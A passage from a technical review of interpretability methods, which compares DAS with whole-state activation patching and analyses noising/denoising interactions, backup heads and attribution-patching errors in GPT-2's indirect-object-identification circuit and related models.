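Arora and colleagues had already seen that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary mappings from inputs to outputs, so they also reported selectivity, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary answers from its score on the real task. The probe was more selective than DAS in all six models with 160 million or more parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that DAS was typically more selective than whole-state patching only in the two smallest of the nine models.

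The benchmark's account of how one model handles negation held up better. In sentences such as "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", the opening "No" allows "any" to follow. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace this information from "No" to "that", "has" and finally "caught", and whole-state patching shows the same path. But DAS also gave 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole state gave at most 0.06. Someone reading only the DAS map could conclude that the network was still relying on that position.

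The sentiment result is much less certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on the same model and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%, which includes 100%. None of the six other models they tried showed an effect reliably above 100% either, although one scored 198.8%. The code trained the direction on patches at the adjective alone but scored it on patches at every position, so training never directly optimised the published score. The 109.8% illustrates the puzzle well but is weak evidence that the direction's effect exceeds the whole state's.

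### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever a paper reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, both alone and together with one other position, and use the larger result. Where the patch covers a whole layer or the final state, the total effect already gives the answer.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose.
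3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state doesn't, do not treat the result as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention each time to see how much of the effect depends on changed attention weights. At "cherished" in layer 10, the check gives a ratio of 8.5 (interval 7.8 to 9.3), and freezing attention removes 89% of the effect. Once the other position to include has been chosen, the whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

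The ratio should use the logit difference rather than accuracy. If patching the whole state already switches every answer, accuracy is at its maximum and can't show that a direction has a larger effect. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the final state, both methods had 100% accuracy.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the direction is the right one. The suspect direction in the toy network that Wu and colleagues discuss has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass this check. If the copied state contains the answer token, the whole-state effect and the learned direction's effect may both come from that token, so the check has to be combined with control sources.

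A low ratio is not evidence against a direction either, since a site may contribute mainly in combination with another position. The whole-state measurement also misses information that takes effect only through three or more positions together, or through the earlier tokens of a phrase.

The check also can't settle the dispute over cancelling signals, because patching the whole state has no effect whether a site holds no signal or two that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that later components receive only the net effect. That is a good reason not to conclude that the site influences the answer on these prompts, but the site could still contain information about the variable.

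### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS is at least restricted to linear directions. Grant and colleagues describe it as activation patching after a change of coordinates, with patching individual neurons as the special case where the coordinates stay the same. But causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible function to define the new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the linear restriction.

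They prove that such a function can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must give different states to different inputs, and every output must be reachable from some state in each layer. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

The result holds because, if every state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated function can determine which inputs a patch has combined, look up what the algorithm would answer, and substitute a state that produces that answer. The patched network then always agrees with the algorithm, but the function supplies the answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an old worry in philosophy that a loose enough definition of computation lets almost any system count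 as running any program. Causal requirements do not prevent this without limits on the function, although philosophers had presumed they would.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on IOI, using an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible function, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with two models that still couldn't do the task after training. Straight directions came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement during training.

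Restricting DAS to linear maps favours straight directions, a preference that Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and suspected that these maps had learned part of the task. The restriction prevents the vacuous result, but effects can still be inflated because the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured requires only one straight direction.

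The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible function failed on the test names. Testing on new material is therefore a useful defence, although their functions did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

### What DAS can still find

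Whole-state patching is a good reference for the size of an effect, but it can't separate variables, so it fails tests such as RAVEL's, in which one attribute has to change while the others stay the same. Separating variables requires finding the right part of the state, which may be spread over many neurons, and DAS was designed to find it. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions a variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

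The original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), shows that a perfect score can conceal a nuisance variable. It found parts of two networks that behaved exactly as the hypotheses predicted. One seemed to represent whether two objects were equal, and the other whether one word entailed another. Further patching with DAS showed that the equality representation could not be broken down into representations of the objects, but the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words, which the initial result had concealed.

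The name-order direction in the IOI circuit, which Makelov and colleagues backed up with evidence from outside DAS, is another success.

Transfer to different sentence structures is a demanding test of a learned direction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) trains a direction on all but one of a set of grammatical constructions and tests it on the one left out. A direction that depends on the details of the training sentences should do poorly. New examples of the same construction are a much easier test, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions usually still had a larger effect than the whole state on such examples. On different constructions, the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 times the total effect, and in more than half of the cases no single direction reliably exceeded the effect of the whole state.

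## How a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network

A patch can give a misleading score even when it copies the right variable along a direction the network uses. Restoring a head that writes "Mary" changes the output much more in a run with no other source for the answer than in one where several other heads already write "Mary". The score therefore depends on both the head and the run that receives the patch.

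### What flows around the patch

Because layers add to the residual stream, every component has a bypass, which consists of the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in its layer. After a patch, the component's output and its bypass come from different prompts.

Write Y(r, m) for the output measure when the bypass carries r and the component writes m. On the clean prompt these values are r and m, and on the corrupted prompt they are r′ and m′. Each direction of patching compares two of the four combinations:

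denoising effect = Y(r′, m) − Y(r′, m′)

noising effect = Y(r, m) − Y(r, m′)

Both compare m with m′, but denoising does so while the bypass is corrupted and noising does so while it is clean. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

interaction = Y(r, m) − Y(r′, m) − Y(r, m′) + Y(r′, m′)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their names for these quantities from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths that carry it. The total effect consists of the component's pure effect (called the pure indirect effect), the bypass's pure effect, and the interaction. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures that effect plus the interaction.

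Calling the denoising effect "pure" is partly a convention, because denoising also measures the component against a particular bypass, the corrupted one. The noising effect could equally be the reference, in which case denoising leaves out the interaction. Unless the interaction is zero, both effects depend on the bypass as well as the component.

### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose the output depends on two inputs, both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. For comparison, the last column describes a network in which each input adds 0.5 to the output.

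| | AND gate | OR gate | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs on (clean run) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one input on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both inputs off (corrupted run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect of each input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect of each input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, noising either input turns the output off, so each input gets a credit of 1. The credits sum to 2, although the total effect is 1. Denoising gives each input a credit of 0, because restoring one leaves the other off. In the OR gate, the denoising credits sum to 2 and the noising credits sum to 0.

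Even without nuisance variables, the credits can't be read as shares of the total. Each input holds a single bit, and the patch copies that bit correctly.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising finds every part of an AND gate and denoising finds every part of an OR gate. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't know which kind of gate to expect, which is a good reason to run both.

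### Head scores in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean partner but three different, newly drawn names, so no name repeated. These are average effects on the logit difference, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0:

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
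|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 and L9H6 rank first and second under denoising, but 12th and 142nd under noising, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the current default for measuring importance. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, makes the model worse at the task.

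The Duplicate Token Heads show the opposite pattern. L3H0 helps signal that a name has already occurred. Restoring that signal in a corrupted run has no effect, probably because the run generally contains no "Mary" for the Name Movers to copy. In a clean run the later heads can use the signal, so removing it lowers the metric by 0.544. The head behaves like an input to an AND gate, and its whole score comes from interaction.

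Neither ranking recovers the published circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of them. But denoising ranks the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers between 4th and 12th, and noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

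### Why similar prompts and compiled models hide interactions

Earlier, the effect of a patch contained a cross-term between the task variable and a nuisance variable. The interaction has the same form, except that the two changes now happen in different places:

interaction = d_mᵀ H d_r

Here d_m is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, d_r is the change in the bypass, and H is the curvature of the later layers, averaged over the states between the four combinations. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. If both changes halve and the curvature stays about the same, the interaction falls to about a quarter and the pure effect to about half. The interaction therefore becomes small relative to the pure effect when the two prompts put the network in similar states.

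Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | 0.603 |
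| Greater-Than | The start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names differ and none repeats | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the year with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt changes only two digits, but the correlation is still low, so similar prompts can produce dissimilar states. The correlation is even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 on IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

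Closely matched prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also hide the mechanism. When the IOI names only swap roles, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second under noising when the names are unrelated.

Some test models have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can use it to grade circuit-finding methods. It stores each variable of the program along its own directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. In the other 30, nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output still had none. A method can therefore do well on these models without having to handle the interactions that make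 the two rankings differ in GPT-2.

### Removing many heads at once

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then make claims about a group. For two components, the noising effect of patching both is

effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

In the AND gate, noising either input lowers the output by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In the OR gate, noising either input has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. Larger groups add a term for every subset of two or more components. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that makes about 67 million terms, none of which appears in the individual scores.

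These terms can be large enough that replacing the outputs of some heads has a larger effect than replacing the outputs of all of them. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the circuit heads' outputs had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

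The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. With the circuit intact, replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so together they help. With the circuit already disabled, replacing them raises it by 1.08, so their outputs then favour the wrong name. Once every head's output comes from the corrupted prompt, the model has little information about either name and should have almost no preference. Consistent with this, the loss from replacing all the heads' outputs is close to the average preference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in the unpatched model.

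This matters for the usual test of a circuit, which disables everything outside it and measures how much performance remains. The result of 1.44 describes only what the other heads do while the circuit is working, not what they would do if it failed.

### Backup heads and heads that push back

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as OR gates. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over from the Name Movers. Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on another language model in which later components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference appears to add only 0.3.

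To find backups, a researcher can disable the main heads and then measure the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a score:

backup score = size of a head's effect with the main heads disabled − size of its effect in the intact model

Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model prevents it from scoring well just because it was always important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a noising effect of 0.05 for L10H2, a Backup Name Mover, in the intact model and 0.31 once the three Name Movers were disabled, a rise of 0.26.

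Another head from the backup group, L11H2, went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Because the effect became smaller, a score computed only from effect sizes would be negative and would miss the change in sign. Researchers should therefore look at the sign as well as the size.

Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers changed in effect by at most 0.02 when the Name Movers were disabled. All three have a smaller noising effect than denoising effect. That gap reflects their interaction with the whole bypass and doesn't identify which other heads they overlap with, so it doesn't establish redundancy with the Name Movers.

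Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the largest change in the Negative Name Mover L10H7, which lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 when the Name Movers are disabled. This change of 1.52 is far larger than any they found among the backups, so much of the apparent repair seems to come from this head no longer suppressing the answer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for this reading more generally. According to its analysis, the opposition already exists in the clean model, and the IOI heads that follow its proposed law are all counterweights to the output. Some of the compensation may not involve specific heads. The paper cites earlier work by Rushing and Nanda that attributed some self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before later components read it. If removing one contribution shrinks the stream, LayerNorm scales up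 the rest.

### Several causes that are each enough

Philosophers call the OR-gate problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies it to interpretability with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Because the bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, someone who tests one cause at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

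Saturation can also hide a neuron's effect. If two neurons both excite a third that is already close to its maximum, removing either one barely changes the third neuron's activation. Mueller warns that if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where one cause acts first and prevents the other from having an effect. Backup heads are an example of preemption. They are easier to find than overdetermining components because a researcher can disable the components already found and look for new effects. With overdetermination, a researcher may have no first component to start from.

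As a partial remedy, Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as disabling components that are on. Switching on either input of an OR gate in the corrupted run produces the output, so activation finds both inputs. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected similar causes to add up more often than they fully replace each other.

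Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a partial overlap of this kind in GPT-2 small. On the Greater-Than task, the performance loss was 0.374 from disabling the layer 1 MLP and 0.517 from disabling the layer 2 MLP, but 1.107 from disabling both, which is 0.216 more than the sum. A search that tested components individually would have found both MLPs, since each had a visible effect, but it would have underestimated their combined effect.

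Causal effects also aren't necessarily transitive. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Likewise, one head may strongly affect a second head, and the second may strongly affect the output, without the first having much effect on the output. Researchers therefore need to test the whole path through a circuit as well as each connection in it.

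### Enough when patched, dispensable when removed

A component can look decisive under patching and unimportant under ablation even in a network without backups. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a network whose components add their contributions and whose answer depends on the sign of the sum. With two components, the construction looks like this:

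| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | +1 | +1 | +2 | A |
| Base | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Base with component 1 patched | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | A |
| Base with component 1 removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either component changes the answer, but removing either one doesn't. Patching changes the sum by 1.5, the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts. Removal changes it by 0.5, the size of the component's contribution on the base prompt. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other.

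The components in this network contribute additively, without interacting, and the two patching effects sum to the total effect of 3. A disagreement between patching and ablation therefore does not by itself show that the network repaired itself.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. The prompts came in two formats, one containing the key itself and the other a coded version that the network had to decode first. Patching one MLP between formats gave a median recovery of 1.043 and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais removed the corresponding directions from that MLP's weights, the network still answered 57% of prompts in the affected format correctly.

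In another copy of the network, the effect of removing one head depended heavily on whether the MLP in the same layer was also removed. Removing the head alone made the network decode keys that needed no decoding, which gave a specific wrong answer on 93% of plain-format prompts. Removing both brought accuracy on plain-format prompts back to 99.7%, but the network then failed to decode coded keys and gave the corresponding wrong answer on 97.7% of those prompts. Anyone who tested only the joint removal would assign the head almost the opposite role.

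A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared patching and zero ablation of whole circuits in a pretrained model. The two effects differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases, and the largest difference was 0.852. On this scale, a patching recovery of 1 means complete recovery.

### Why report interactions instead of removing them

Each obvious way to measure a component's effect without interactions has a drawback. Denoising alone shows almost no effect for heads that work only together with others. Closely matched prompts shrink the interactions but can hide parts of the circuit. Patching groups of components adds interactions between the members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that fully controlling for interactions would require searching over combinations of components, which is impractical in large models.

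They recommend reporting interactions as findings, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection in younger people and lower it in older people. An average over all ages would describe neither group well. Similarly, a head with a large interaction has no single importance score, and its denoising and noising effects are more informative together than either is alone.

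They also propose, more strongly, that interactions reveal what a head does. In the IOI circuit, the pattern of pure effect and interaction largely matches the published groups of heads. Name Movers have a large pure effect and a negative interaction, while S-Inhibition and Duplicate Token heads have almost no pure effect and a positive interaction.

But interactions with the same sign can have different causes, as with the positive interactions of the Duplicate Token Heads and the Negative Name Movers. Disabling an S-Inhibition head makes the Duplicate Token Heads less useful because it removes the route for their signal. It also makes the Negative Name Movers less harmful. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish these relationships.

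Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs in GPT-2 partly because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups by disabling heads in combination. They warn that interactions would be harder to read in a model where each component has a mixture of roles. The interaction is therefore better supported as a warning than as a label for a component's role. It takes little computation, since a researcher only has to patch each component in both directions. When the value is large, a claim about the component should also state the conditions under which it holds.

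### States that one-at-a-time patching never reaches

Kadu and colleagues ask which interactions a researcher could detect by patching one place at a time. Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes each head's output, a for A and b for B. B computes b = 2a, and in the unpatched run a = 1 and b = 2. When the researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, so (a, b) moves along the line b = 2a. Patching B doesn't change a, so (a, b) moves along the line a = 1. Every state lies on one of these two lines, however many sources the researcher tries.

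Now add the term (a − 1)(b − 2a) to any theory of how the two heads determine the output:

| Intervention | a | b | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch A to 3 and let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Patch B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Patch A to 3 and hold B at 2 | 3 | 2 | −8 |
| Patch A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The theories with and without the term fit every single patch equally well, but they disagree about what happens when both heads change. With A at 3, changing B from 2 to 5 raises the added term from −8 to −2, so B's effect differs by 6 between the two theories. In general, if B computes b = ma + c and A's unpatched value is a₀, the invisible term is

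(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Multiplying the invisible term by any other polynomial gives another invisible term. Kadu and colleagues considered all theories that are polynomials of degree three or less. With straight-line connections, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of this space of polynomials undetermined for two sites and 71.4% for five.

Whether a term can be completely invisible to single patches depends on how B responds to A. If B instead responds through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or more can be completely invisible. If it responds through a softmax, as in attention, no polynomial term can be. In trained models, B's outputs also scatter around any fitted line, so single patches provide some evidence about every such term, though that evidence can be very weak.

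To see how weak, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each run patched a pair of attention layers separately and together. In 171 runs, the mean square of the product term was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching. The ratio exceeded 95% of random alternatives in 180 runs. They chose this analysis after seeing the data and reduced each layer's output to one number. The result shows that the interaction would be hard to detect with single patches if it existed, but it doesn't show that these models contain it.

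The comparison also requires varying single and joint patches over the same range of values. Kadu and colleagues first used a wider range for the single patches, and joint patching seemed to provide weaker evidence about at least one possible term in 105 runs. When they used the same range for both, this happened in 9 runs.

### The four-run test

Measuring whether B's effect changes with A takes four runs. Write Y(u, v) for the output measure when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, with 0 for an unpatched value. Then

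change in B's effect = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of B when A is patched, and the second is its effect when A is unpatched. This is the interaction formula again, with a chosen head in place of the bypass. Patching one head at a time doesn't provide the two runs in the first bracket, because B recomputes whenever the researcher patches A alone.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to four S-Inhibition heads and three Name Movers in GPT-2 small, using three prompts and 256 combinations of replacement values for each pair of heads. In the median case, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the combinations), or about 0.007 logits. The largest deviation in each case was much higher, with a median of 17.4%.

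A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, and in every template the change met both criteria for being small. One criterion required the change to be below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. In the first experiment, that range was usually about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the threshold is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

The comparison with the control heads, four early heads with no known role in the task, remains unresolved. Most of the control results were too small to separate clearly from the computation's numerical noise. Only 111 of 268 cases exceeded that noise by a factor of ten, compared with all 281 cases from the published circuit. The preregistered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still treat the overall result as exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because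 the controls came from layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads from layers 7 and 8.

The 2.62% figure is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, because the four-run test fixes the Name Mover's output. S-Inhibition heads are thought to work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend and hence what they write, and the test excludes this effect. It shows that once both outputs are fixed, their effects on the answer nearly add up. A strong dependence can still exist in how the network produces those outputs.

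Kadu and colleagues also checked whether a model fitted to single patches could replace the missing joint-patch runs. Its median error in predicting the change in the Name Mover's effect was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero. In this case, running the joint patches was much safer than extrapolating from single ones.

### Errors added by gradient approximations

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching in large searches, adds its own errors. Zhang and Wang measured these errors in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7.4% to 68.7% of the spread of true effects.

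Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. On the IOI task, exact patching ranked head L4H11 seventh. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, just too low to make a list with as many heads as the published circuit.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the curvature term, ½ dᵀHd, which takes about one extra backward pass per component. The correction moved L4H11 up to 12th. Dividing the magnitude of the curvature term by that of the original estimate also gives a warning score. L4H11 scored 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In tests on Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of flagged components were that far off.

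The correction can increase the error when the patch changes the state by a large amount. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one lowered the error to 18.0%.

Correcting the error in attribution patching does not remove the interaction. The error comes from curvature along the component's own change, while the interaction comes from curvature between that change and the change in the bypass. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the exact patching effect in the chosen direction, which for L9H9 is 0.294 for noising and 2.575 for denoising.
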